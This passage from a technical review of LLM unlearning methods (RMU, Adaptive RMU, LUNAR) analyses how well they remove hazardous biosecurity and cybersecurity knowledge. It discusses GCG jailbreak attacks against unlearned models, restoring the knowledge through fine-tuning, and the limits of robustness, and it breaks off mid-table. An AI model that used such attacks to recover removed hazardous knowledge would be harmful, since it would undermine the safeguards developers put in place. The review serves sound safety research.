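| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
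| MT-Bench | 7.33 → 7.10 | 7.65 → 7.59 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU removed most of the models' advantage over guessing on both hazardous subjects and lowered MMLU scores by only one or two points. Accuracy didn't quite fall to chance. On the 1,273 biosecurity questions, guessing would give a score within about 2.4 points of 25% in 95% of attempts, and all three models scored well above that range. Accuracy on the WMDP chemistry questions changed little, staying at 45.8% on Zephyr-7B and falling by 3.2 points on Yi-34B, so RMU didn't impair every technical subject.

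The comparison methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. It left biosecurity accuracy at 43.8% and reduced MMLU to 51.2% and MT-Bench to 1.43. SSD shrinks the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. It left biosecurity accuracy at 50.2% and reduced MMLU to 40.7%. LLMU, the output-based method, barely reduced biosecurity accuracy.

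However, these were not strong baselines. SCRUB and SSD were designed for image classifiers, and Li and colleagues adapted them to language models. They also point out that SCRUB does badly when most of the relevant training data are unavailable, as was the case here. The comparison didn't include NPO.

The forgetting carried over from the training texts to the multiple-choice questions, but this transfer was made easier by overlap, since the forget set included the papers from which experts had written the biosecurity questions. Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these was close to accuracy on the public questions both before and after unlearning, so the public benchmark seems to be a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous material of the same kind.

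Li and colleagues then trained linear probes on half of the questions to look for the missing knowledge inside the model. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance on the other half. The researchers took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge superficially, although fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the scores.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

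Most of the harm doesn't show up in the overall MMLU score, because virology is one of 57 subjects and a 26-point fall there lowers the total by less than half a point. Zephyr-7B fell to about chance on introductory virology, which a medical student might reasonably ask about. Computer security scores fell by 20 to 38 points, depending on the model. Scores in college biology and college computer science held up far better.

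The choice of retain set explains much of this pattern. The retain loss on Wikitext penalizes changes to the model's representations of ordinary encyclopaedic prose, but it does little to separate basic virology from hazardous virology. Representations of text similar to the forget set can therefore shift along with it without raising the loss much.

Li and colleagues found similar problems when they used RMU to remove ordinary academic subjects from Zephyr-7B, training on textbook passages:

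| Subject removed | Accuracy on it | Related subject to keep | Accuracy on that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2 |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 |

Jurisprudence lost 34 points, more than the 29 lost by the law subjects that RMU was meant to remove. Econometrics lost only 4. RMU can evidently separate some neighbouring subjects from the ones it targets, but users would have to test each one to find out which.

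Li and colleagues suggest that, for hazardous knowledge, a company could serve the unlearned model to the public and give vetted virologists or security professionals access to the original. This would help specialists, but the company would have to check who they are, and a student with a basic question would still get the damaged model.

### Gibberish answers

An RMU model often answers questions about the forgotten subject with gibberish. Li and colleagues showed this with GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of odd tokens to add to a prompt so that the model complies. They tested it on one biosecurity question and one cybersecurity question that the original Yi-34B refused to answer. The attack made the original model comply in fewer than 50 steps. After 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours, the RMU version still produced nothing useful. Its biosecurity reply mostly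 repeated the words "A" and "more", and its cybersecurity reply was largely commas and the letter A. Two prompts are too few to establish that the model resists such attacks in general.

*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* gives an example in which Llama 2 7B was supposed to forget one of PISTOL's invented contracts. When asked for the contract's effective date, the RMU model gave a meaningless number, then repeated quotation marks and the word "name" over and over. The NPO model gave a wrong date, and the LUNAR model responded that it could not determine the date.

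RMU's loss doesn't specify what the model should answer. The later layers keep their original weights but now receive vectors unlike those they normally process. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* argues theoretically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical text.

Gibberish is a poor reply to a legitimate question. The user can't tell whether the model lacks the information, refuses to discuss the subject or has broken, so they don't know whether to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Gibberish also reveals which subjects the developer removed, since anyone can try different topics until the output becomes incoherent. And it is far from the usual ideal of unlearning, because a model that had never seen the forget set would still write fluent sentences about it.

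Nobody will mistake gibberish for a fact, which is an advantage over the fluent but made-up answers of an NPO model. If a user asks about drug doses, for example, obvious nonsense is safer than a plausible wrong number.

The standard scores barely measure this behaviour. WMDP doesn't require the model to write sentences. MT-Bench requires written replies, but on general topics, where RMU leaves the model mostly intact. A model can therefore score 7.10 on MT-Bench and still give incoherent answers to every question about viruses.

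### RMU as a baseline in later work

RMU is still among the most widely used unlearning methods, as Shkabrii and colleagues noted in November 2026. Chen and colleagues reproduced its original result on the original model, Zephyr-7B. Accuracy fell to 28.8% on biosecurity and 28.0% on cybersecurity, and was 56.9% on MMLU. Their own method did only slightly better.

Results on other models are less encouraging. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) combined forgetting and retention in one score by correcting WMDP and MMLU accuracy for chance and multiplying the results. A model that forgot everything and kept an MMLU accuracy of 57% would score about 0.43. RMU raised the score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, from which Zephyr-7B derives. The score barely changed on the other three models, staying at 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.30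 for Qwen2.5-7B and rising from 0.27 to 0.28 for Olmo3-7B. Atil and colleagues also found that the best value of $\alpha$ varied greatly between models, so better tuning might have helped.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, stopped every method once the unlearned model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted a small fixed amount from the original model's. Within that limit, RMU and NPO hardly lowered the probability of correct biosecurity answers on Llama 3.1 8B. Two features of the test worked against RMU. The retain text came from the same domain as the forget text, which Li and colleagues had found less effective, and each method's settings were chosen for how well the forgetting survived later fine-tuning, which may not be the settings that forget most before it. Still, a developer may well need both low side effects and durable forgetting, and RMU didn't provide both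 in this test.

RMU does worst on individual facts. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* compared it with six other unlearning methods, including LUNAR, on PISTOL and TOFU with five models. RMU's Deviation Score was the worst in six of the ten comparisons and second or third worst in the rest. On PISTOL, its forget ROUGE-1 was between 0.355 and 0.602, so the models still reproduced much of the contract information they were meant to forget. The paper used one learning rate for RMU but adjusted the rate by model for most of the other methods, which may account for some of the gap.

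The task itself probably explains more. RMU works best when the retain text is very different from the forget text, as with Wikipedia articles and virology papers. In PISTOL, a question about a contract to forget may differ from one about a contract to keep only in the names of the two companies.

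## Length and layer: why RMU works early in the network, and Adaptive RMU

Anyone who uses RMU has to choose the target's length, the coefficient $c$, and the layer at which to apply it. Li and colleagues used a length of 6.5 at layer 7 for Zephyr-7B. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025) try to explain why RMU works and which lengths and layers suit it. Their theory has a gap, but their measurements are more useful because they show where in the network RMU fails. The measurements also led to Adaptive RMU, a variant that derives the target's length from the representations.

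### From a random target to low confidence

The theory starts with an assumption about a successfully unlearned model. At layer $\ell$, every token $t$ of a forget-set text has the representation

$$h_\ell(t) = c\,u+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\eta I)$$

The error $\epsilon$ is small, differs from token to token, and follows a bell curve centred on zero with variance $\eta$ in each coordinate. Let $g$ stand for all the layers after $\ell$, so that the logits are $W_U\,g(h_\ell)$. Since $\epsilon$ is small, a first-order expansion gives

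$$W_U\,g(cu+\epsilon)\approx W_U\,g(cu)+W_U J\epsilon$$

where the matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of $g$ at the point $cu$. A linear function of a normally distributed vector also has a normal distribution, so

$$\text{logits}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(W_U\,g(cu),\;\eta\,W_U JJ^{\top}W_U^{\top}\big)$$

Dang, Pham and colleagues conclude that the logits of an RMU model are partly random. They take this randomness as a sign of low confidence, which would explain the model's wrong and nonsensical answers.

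The last step doesn't follow. The formula describes how the logits vary between prompts, but confidence depends on how far the top logit exceeds the others on a single prompt. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the noise is tiny. If $W_U\,g(cu)$ is $(8,1,0)$, the model gives the first token a probability of 99.9% on every forbidden question. If it is $(1,0.9,0.8)$, the first token gets only 37%. Both cases fit the formula because it doesn't specify the value of $g(cu)$.

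The paper also suggests that a larger $c$ makes the logits more random, because the entries of $cu$ have a variance proportional to $c^2$. But $u$ is drawn once, before training, so that variance describes how the target differs between training runs with different seeds. Within one unlearned model, $cu$ is constant and can't make the answer to one question differ from the answer to another. Only $\epsilon$ can do that, and the assumption makes $\epsilon$ small. In a model that rescales each block's input to a standard length, as Zephyr-7B does, a larger $c$ should even make the logits steadier, because noise of a given size changes the direction of a longer vector less.

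It is still reasonable to expect low confidence, since neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs such as $cu$. But this is an observed tendency, so we need measurements to show that it holds for RMU.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, by some of the same researchers, argues from the loss on the original answer instead. If a small random vector $v$, with mean zero and variance $\mu$ in each coordinate, shifts a representation $z$, the average loss becomes

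$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[\mathcal{L}(z+v)\big]\approx\mathcal{L}(z)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\text{Tr}(H)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $z$. If the loss curves upwards around $z$, the added term is positive, so random shifts make the original answer less likely on average. This argument doesn't depend on confidence at all. It fits RMU only loosely, though, because RMU's shift is large and always heads for the same point.

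### Measuring confidence

To test their idea, Dang, Pham and colleagues compared Zephyr-7B before and after RMU on the 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They had each model write 30 tokens per question, always taking the most likely token, and recorded the highest logit at every step. The original model's values were widely spread, while the RMU model's peaked lower and clustered more tightly, roughly in a bell curve.

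The lower peak supports the claim of low confidence, but the maximum logit is an imperfect measure of confidence. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so $(12,4,2)$ and $(8,0,-2)$ give identical probabilities although their maxima differ by 4. The tight clustering also looks more like many different questions ending up at nearly the same point than like added randomness.

In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), Hager, Zeng and Andrews use RMU's effect on confidence to train a probe that estimates from a model's internal state whether its answer is correct. Such a probe is hard to train when the only available questions are so easy that the model almost never gets them wrong. They used unlearning to make a copy of the model unsure of the easy questions, trained the probe on that copy, and then applied it to the original model on harder questions.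 The probe can transfer only if the artificial uncertainty resembles real uncertainty.

In a small comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, RMU lowered the probe's calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and the model's accuracy, from 0.230 to 0.172. The probe's score for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, didn't improve, going from 0.687 to 0.679. Gradient ascent did better on both measures, with 0.077 and 0.748, so Hager and colleagues used it for their main experiments. RMU seems to produce something that partly resembles uncertainty, but a test of one small model on 400 questions isn't enough to be sure.

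### What a longer target does

The coefficient $c$ affects the direction of the forget-set representations as well as their length. Dang, Pham and colleagues derive this by asking which $c$ would change the later layers' output least, given the average forget-set representation $\bar h$. Leaving out the small error, the answer is

$$c=\frac{\lVert J\bar h\rVert}{\lVert Ju\rVert}\cos(Ju,\,J\bar h)$$

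where $J$ now holds the derivatives at $\bar h$. They read this as showing that a larger $c$ goes with closer alignment between $u$ and the representations. The calculation runs in the wrong direction, however. It holds $\bar h$ still and adjusts $c$, whereas RMU holds $c$ still and moves the representations.

A simpler argument gives the same conclusion. Suppose a representation has length 4 and is perpendicular to $u$, and training moves it halfway to the target $cu$, which has length $c$. Its cosine with $u$ is $c/\sqrt{c^2+16}$, which is 0.45 for $c=2$, 0.85 for $c=6.5$ and 0.98 for $c=20$. With a longer target, even incomplete training leaves the representation pointing mostly along $u$.

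This matches measurements in Zephyr-7B at layer 7, where the cosines between $u$ and the forget-set representations rose with $c$ and peaked close to 1 at the larger values of $c$. The assumption that every token's representation ends up near $cu$ is therefore more realistic for long targets than for short ones.

Longer targets also made WMDP accuracy fall faster and further, but they significantly lowered MMLU accuracy. One would expect this if the same MLP weights handle both hazardous and ordinary text, since a longer target requires a larger change to those weights.

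### Why a fixed length fails in later layers

Dang, Pham and colleagues next kept $c$ at 6.5 and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and largely failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the forget-set representations started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5, their length barely changed, and the forget loss didn't converge.

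The squared distance to $cu$ has the same minimum wherever a representation starts, so a long starting vector doesn't by itself prevent convergence. The direction of the gradient is more informative. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives the gradient as proportional to $h-cu$, so a descent step shrinks the old representation and adds a multiple of $u$. The table shows this for two illustrative lengths, with the old representation perpendicular to $u$ and $c=6.5$.

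| | Starting length 4 | Starting length 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the target | 58 | 942 |
| Share of the squared gradient that shrinks the old representation | 27% | 96% |
| Turn in direction from adding $cu$ to the old representation | 58° | 12° |

Adding $u$ is comparatively easy, because the three trainable MLP blocks can write the same vector for every hazardous token. Shrinking the old representation is harder, because it is the sum of everything the earlier layers wrote, and the blocks would have to cancel a different vector for each token. If training only adds $u$, a representation of length 4 ends up pointing mostly along $u$, while one of length 30 turns by only 12 degrees. In the second case, the later layers receive almost the same direction as before and can still produce the answer.

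The retain term makes the problem worse, because the same $\alpha$ penalizes a given relative shift much more heavily in later layers, where representations are longer. With $\alpha=1200$, shifting a retain-set representation by 1% of its length adds 1.9 to the loss if the length is 4, but 108 if it is 30.

A separate measurement by Dang, Pham and colleagues supports this. They added a fixed noise vector to the average forget-set representation in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and measured how much the output of later layers changed relative to its size. The relative change was smaller in deeper layers. A disturbance large enough to ruin an answer when added early in the network may therefore be too small when added later.

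### Adaptive RMU

Adaptive RMU replaces the fixed length with a multiple of the length the representation had in the frozen model:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{forget}}\big\lVert h_\ell(x)-\beta\,\lVert h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}(x)\rVert\,u\big\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{retain}}\big\lVert h_\ell(x)-h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the average representation of the tokens in $x$, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. The retain term is the same as in RMU. In pseudocode:

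```
draw u with entries from U(0, 1) and scale it to length 1
for step = 1 to T:
    take a forget batch x_F and a retain batch x_R
    compute h(x_F) and h(x_R) at layer ℓ of the model in training
    compute h_frozen(x_F) and h_frozen(x_R) at layer ℓ of the frozen model
    target = β * length(h_frozen(x_F)) * u
    loss = ||h(x_F) - target||² + α * ||h(x_R) - h_frozen(x_R)||²
    update the model in training by gradient descent on the loss
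return the model in training
```

With $\beta=5$, a representation of length 4 gets a target of length 20, and one of length 30 gets a target of length 150. Adding the target turns both by 79 degrees. The change also restores the balance between the two terms. If representations are $s$ times as long at one layer as at another, both terms are $s^2$ times as large, so the same $\alpha$ gives the same balance at both layers. The method takes no more computation than RMU, since the program can compute each frozen length once and store it.

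In the experiments, Dang, Pham and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1200, trained for 500 steps and updated layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. They tried values of 2, 3, 5 and 10 for $\beta$ and reported results for 5. For Zephyr-7B at layer 7 they were:

| | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

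The improvement is small, though the paper presents it as a new state of the art. RMU's scores were slightly above the range for random guessing (25%, give or take about 2 points). Adaptive RMU lowered them by a few points, into that range, but lost 1.8 more points of general knowledge. A larger $c$ in ordinary RMU has the same two effects. At layer 7, $\beta=5$ gives a longer target than RMU's 6.5 wherever the original representation is longer than 1.3.

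A score of 23.7% is no better than one of 25%. Forgetting can go too far, making a fact less likely in the model's output than if the model had never learned it. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) found this using invented people and their birthplaces. After RMU, the small model Qwen3-0.6B gave the forgotten city a log-probability 7.8 lower on average than a model that had never learned about these people, which makes the city about 2,400 times less likely. For people that neither model knew, the difference was only 1.2 and within the margin of error.

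### Does it work at most layers?

The case for Adaptive RMU depends more on the sweep across layers. On average over layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU lowered biosecurity accuracy by 13.1 points more than RMU did, and cybersecurity accuracy by 3.6 points more. Over layers 11 to 31, the differences were 15.6 and 9.6 points. The paper's overall averages of 14.3 and 6.6 points give the two groups equal weight, although one has 8 layers and the other has 21. Weighting every layer equally gives about 14.9 and 7.9 points.

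The comparison favors Adaptive RMU because ordinary RMU kept the length $c$ at 6.5 even in layers where that was plainly too short. A developer could also raise $c$ at those layers. The gain shows that the length should depend on the layer, but not that Adaptive RMU's rule works better than a fixed length chosen well for each layer.

Dang, Pham and colleagues also ran Adaptive RMU on three other models. Each cell below gives biosecurity accuracy followed by MMLU accuracy.

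| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 8 | 63.3 / 59.9 | 33.7 / 60.1 | 24.5 / 47.3 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 |
| 16 | 34.8 / 53.3 | 41.4 / 61.1 | 35.0 / 57.3 |
| 21 | 41.0 / 59.3 | 33.7 / 60.8 | 42.0 / 58.1 |
| 26 | 46.0 / 59.7 | 62.2 / 61.7 | 62.2 / 58.7 |
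| 31 | 64.8 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 |

Layer 7 worked well in all three models, but neighbouring layers could behave very differently. In Yi-6B, the method removed almost all the target knowledge at layer 7 and almost none at layer 8. In Mistral-7B, it removed the target knowledge at layer 11 but lowered the MMLU score by 24 points. Biosecurity accuracy fell below 40% at 17 of the 29 layers tested in Yi-6B, 16 in Mistral-7B and only 8 in Llama-3-8B, so the claim that the method works at most layers is too strong. At layer 31, the method had almost no effect in any model, possibly because the target vectors there are very long and 500 small updates to three MLP blocks can't move the activations that far.

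Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, entered Adaptive RMU in a public competition to remove invented personal details, stories and real documents from OLMo models, and came fourth. In the one-billion-parameter model, they tried every group of three consecutive layers from 0 to 15. They got the best overall score with layers 12 to 14 and concluded that individual facts are easier to unlearn late in the network than early.

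Their scores only partly support this. The combined score for forgetting and retention was higher at layers 5 to 7 (0.637) than at layers 12 to 14 (0.565). The later layers scored higher overall because they did far better (0.835 versus 0.357) against membership inference, a test of whether an outsider can tell which texts the model trained on. MMLU doesn't help choose between the layers, since this small model scored close to chance at every setting. The experiment suggests that unlearning at later layers leaves fewer statistical traces of the training texts, but not that it improves forgetting.

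### What the length rule leaves open

Dang, Pham and colleagues acknowledge that a developer still has to find $\beta$ by trial. They argue that this takes far less work than tuning RMU, which requires searching over both $c$ and the layer. Adaptive RMU does save work if one value of $\beta$ suits every layer, but the developer still has to choose the layer.

The best length also doesn't seem to depend only on the length of the original representations. As a baseline, *REVS* (2024) used a version of RMU aimed at single sensitive tokens, always at layer 7. For Llama-3-8B, the search selected $c=1$ for social security numbers and $c=1000$ for email addresses. For GPT-J-6B, it selected 1000 and 0.16, respectively. The two kinds of text are unlikely to differ a thousandfold in representation length within one model, so no single $\beta$ could reproduce both choices. Some of the spread may be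 an accident of the search, which also varied $\alpha$ and the learning rate. Other researchers still use the original settings. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), for example, ran a related method, BLUR, with a coefficient of 6.5 at layer 7.

Kaleem found that RMU can fail even when the target has a suitable length. RMU removed the invented birthplaces from Qwen3-0.6B after 1,000 steps, with a target 3.5 times as long as the average token's representation, placed three quarters of the way through the network. The same approach never worked on the older and smaller GPT-2.

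An earlier attempt on GPT-2 had failed because the representation at the first position had a length of about 3,000, while the others were around 87. The loss squares distances, so that position counted for as much as roughly 1,200 ordinary tokens, and almost the entire update went into changing that representation. Kaleem then left the first position out of the loss. This matters for Adaptive RMU too, because Dosajh and Sanghi write its loss with a separate target length for each token, which would give such a position a very large target length.

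Like RMU, Adaptive RMU also works poorly when the retain and forget texts are closely related. When Dang, Pham and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with ordinary biology papers and programming text as the retain set, unlearning had almost no effect on Zephyr-7B at most layers. At layers 6 and 10, biosecurity accuracy fell below 30%, but MMLU accuracy also fell to about 30%. The researchers attribute this to shared vocabulary. In biology, 20.8% of the single words and 5.5% of the word pairs in the retain texts overlapped with the forget texts, compared with 27.5% and 12.3% in cybersecurity.

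Removing academic subjects caused similar damage even with Wikipedia as the retain set. At layer 7, accuracy fell to between 23.8% and 27.0% on economics, law and physics, but it also fell from 58.9% to 39.4% on the remaining MMLU subjects. A better target length doesn't help the model distinguish what it should forget from the rest.

### Resistance to adversarial prompts

In Li and colleagues' two-prompt test, the automated attack GCG failed against an RMU model. Dang, Pham and colleagues explain this with the assumption they used for confidence, that every token of a hazardous prompt ends up at $cu$. GCG uses the model's weights to calculate gradients, which estimate how changing each prompt token would affect the probability of a desired reply, and it chooses replacements based on them. Under the assumption, changing the wording doesn't change what the later layers receive, so the gradients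 are close to zero and GCG can't use them to choose replacements.

This argument holds only if $\epsilon$ is close to zero, whereas the argument about confidence relied on $\epsilon$ to make the logits random. It also assumes that the altered prompt still counts as forget-set text. An attacker looks for wording that the model doesn't treat as hazardous, so that its representations never move to $cu$. Near-zero gradients make such wording harder to find, but it may still exist.

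The explanation covers only attackers who have the weights and use gradients to search for prompts. Dang, Pham and colleagues leave attacks through a public interface to future work. Someone with the weights can also change the model itself, and *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* cites several studies in which further training or changes to internal directions restored unlearned knowledge.

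## LUNAR: moving representations to where the model says it cannot answer

RMU does not control what the model replies, and it is poor at removing one contract from a set of twenty similar ones. LUNAR (Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection) is meant to fix both problems by using most chat models' existing ability to decline a question. The *inability state* is the region of activation space from which a model replies that it cannot or does not know how to answer. LUNAR changes the weights so that questions about the forget set also produce activations in this region.

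### Reference prompts and the unlearning vector

To locate the inability state, a developer needs *reference prompts*, which the model already declines to answer. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* uses two kinds. The first is harmful requests, about topics such as fraud, harassment and disinformation, which safety-trained models refuse. The second is 200 questions that GPT-4 wrote about things that don't exist, such as the rules of an imaginary sport called ftszeqohwq. A well-trained chat model replies that it doesn't know the sport.

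The *unlearning vector* $r$ is the mean activation at layer $\ell$ on the reference prompts minus the mean on the forget set. Most steering vectors are computed from opposite groups of prompts, but these two groups aren't opposites. A request for help with fraud and a question about a T-shirt contract differ in subject, wording and much else, and $r$ includes all those differences. LUNAR's developers conjecture that opposites aren't necessary, because the middle layers represent prompts abstractly enough for one vector to shift one group's activations to the other's. Their results support this. Unlearning also requires less precision than steering. A steering vector should change one behaviour and leave the rest of the answer intact, but in unlearning it doesn't matter if the shift ruins the rest of the answer.

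It matters if the model gives a false reason for declining to answer. A vector computed from harmful requests may partly represent harm, so the model might respond to a harmless question about a contract by objecting to illegal activity. LUNAR addresses this problem through its choice of layer.

### Training one matrix

LUNAR's loss has the same two parts as the steering loss described earlier, with $r$ as the shift:

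$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big\lVert h_\ell-(h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}+r)\big\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big\lVert h_\ell-h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}\big\rVert^2$$

LUNAR balances forgetting and retaining through the ratio of training examples, rather than through a weight on the retain part like RMU's $\alpha$. The developers train on all the forget examples and an equal number of randomly chosen retain examples.

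LUNAR updates only the MLP down-projection $W$ in one layer, whereas RMU updates MLP weights in three layers. LUNAR targets the MLP partly because earlier research had linked MLP blocks to stored facts, but the method can work even if the chosen layer doesn't store them. The layer adds its MLP output to the residual stream, so shifting that output by $r$ shifts the activation by $r$.

The inputs to $W$ also stay fixed during training, so a program can run the full model over the data once, store those inputs with the desired outputs, and train the matrix on its own. Most other methods run the whole model again in each epoch (pass through the data). LUNAR's developers estimate that their method uses about 20 times less computation over 20 epochs. Their estimate counts the choice of layer as part of a single forward pass, though choosing the layer also involves generating replies at each candidate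 layer.

### The least-squares solution

With the inputs and outputs fixed, training $W$ is ordinary linear regression. Let each row of $H$ be the input to $W$ for one token, and let the matching row of $A$ be the desired output, which is the original output plus $r$ for forget-set tokens and just the original output for retain-set tokens. With $W$ transposed so that it acts on rows, the problem is

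$$\min_W \lVert HW-A\rVert^2$$

Expanding the square gives $\text{Tr}(W^\top H^\top HW)-2\,\text{Tr}(W^\top H^\top A)$ plus a constant. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives

$$H^\top H\,W=H^\top A$$

If $H^\top H$ has an inverse, the only solution is $W=(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top A$. But it has an inverse only when no nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Hv=0$, and in practice such vectors usually exist. In Llama 2 7B, each row of $H$ has 11,008 entries. Forgetting one PISTOL contract involves 20 forget questions and 20 retain questions, which at a few dozen tokens each give only one or two thousand rows. Because $H$ then has fewer rows than columns, infinitely many matrices fit the training data equally well and differ only in their outputs on other text.

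A ridge term, $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ with $\lambda>0$, singles out one of them:

$$\hat W=(H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top A$$

For any nonzero $v$, $v^\top(H^\top H+\lambda I)v=\lVert Hv\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert v\rVert^2$ is positive, so the inverse always exists and the solution is unique.

However, this unique solution would be a bad one for a language model. The penalty pulls $W$ towards zero, so for any input orthogonal to all the training inputs, the new matrix outputs nothing at all. The layer would lose much of what it did for unrelated text. Penalising the distance from the original matrix $W_0$ avoids this:

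$$\hat W=W_0+(H^\top H+\lambda I)^{-1}H^\top(A-HW_0)$$

The rows of $A-HW_0$ are $r$ for forget-set tokens and zero for retain-set tokens, so the formula adds a correction to the old weights that has no effect on inputs orthogonal to the training data.

In practice, LUNAR uses gradient descent because inverting such a large matrix is slow. The loss is convex, so gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches the minimum. When it starts from $W_0$, plain gradient descent also avoids the problem with the ridge solution. The gradient $2H^\top(HW-A)$ is a combination of training inputs, so the updates never change what $W$ does to inputs orthogonal to them.

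### When the shift leaks

LUNAR separates the forget and retain sets better when their inputs to $W$ overlap less. Suppose the input has two coordinates, the output is a single number and the original weights are $(1,1)$. The forget input is $(1,0)$ and the retain input is $(0,1)$, so both outputs are 1. To raise the forget output by 2, training changes the weights to $(3,1)$. The forget output becomes 3 and the retain output stays at 1. The fit is exact because the inputs are orthogonal, so changing the first weight doesn't affect the retain output.

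Now suppose each input is a single number, 1 for the forget example and 0.2 for the retain example, and the original weight is 1. The outputs are 1 and 0.2, and the desired outputs after a shift of 2 are 3 and 0.2. Training minimises

$$(w-3)^2+(0.2w-0.2)^2$$

which gives

$$w=\frac{3+0.04}{1+0.04}\approx2.92$$

The forget output comes close to its target, but the retain output rises from 0.2 to about 0.58, so almost a fifth of the shift has leaked into it. With 25 identical retain examples instead of one, the best weight would be $4/2=2$. The retain output would rise only to 0.4, but the forget example would get half of its intended shift.

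With thousands of coordinates, the matrix can separate overlapping inputs, provided that none is a combination of the others, but it cannot separate identical ones. Each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two PISTOL questions that both begin "What was the effective date of the contract between" have identical vectors until the first company name. If the loss covers every token position, as the paper describes, those opening words have two conflicting targets, and the best compromise is to shift their vectors by half of $r$.

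Measured leakage was nevertheless tiny. In Llama2-7B, the average distance between activations before and after unlearning was zero for both the forget set and the retain set up to layer 18. The forget set's distance jumped to 0.010 at layer 19, where LUNAR made its change, and reached 0.052 at layer 32. The retain set's distance never exceeded 0.001 at the layers reported. An average over all tokens would be unlikely to be this low if the opening words had moved by half of $r$, so either the measurement or the loss probably concentrates on later tokens.

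### Choosing the layer

LUNAR chooses the layer after computing the unlearning vectors and before changing any weights. For each candidate layer, it generates replies to forget-set questions with the activations redirected and turns each reply into a sentence embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. It then calculates two cosine similarities. $s_1$ is the similarity between the replies and a list of desired refusals, such as an apology for not having access to the information. $s_2$ is the similarity between the replies and refusals that give the wrong reason, such as danger or unethical conduct. LUNAR uses the layer with the largest $s_1-s_2$.

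If one layer scores 0.70 and 0.50 and another scores 0.65 and 0.30, the second is better because the difference between its scores is 0.35 rather than 0.20. Its replies are slightly less like the desired refusals but much less likely to accuse the user.

Simpler tests were less reliable. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" doesn't show whether the rest of the reply makes sense. Other researchers have used the probability that a reply starts with "I", but the LUNAR paper reports that maximising this probability could produce strings of repeated "I"s.

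The method selected layer 19 for Llama2-7B, 16 for Llama3-8B, 18 for Gemma-7B, 21 for Qwen2-7B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B, all far later than RMU's usual layer 7. The LUNAR paper suggests that by the middle of the network the model has gathered enough information to distinguish one contract from another, and that an earlier change disrupts this process for both contracts.

### Results on PISTOL and TOFU

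The main measure in the final NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper is the Deviation Score, where zero means that the model reproduces nothing from the forget set and everything from the retain set. A model with a forget ROUGE-1 of 0.05 and a retain ROUGE-1 of 0.94 misses the two targets by 0.05 and 0.06, so it scores

$$100\sqrt{0.05^2+0.06^2}\approx7.8$$

LUNAR also scored 7.8 on Llama2-7B, but its ROUGE-1 scores were 0.007 on the data it was meant to forget and 0.922 on the contracts it should have kept. Nearly all of its deviation came from damage to the kept contracts, which the combined score doesn't show.

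These are the Deviation Scores for forgetting one PISTOL contract:

| Model | Retrained model | Best other method | RMU | LUNAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
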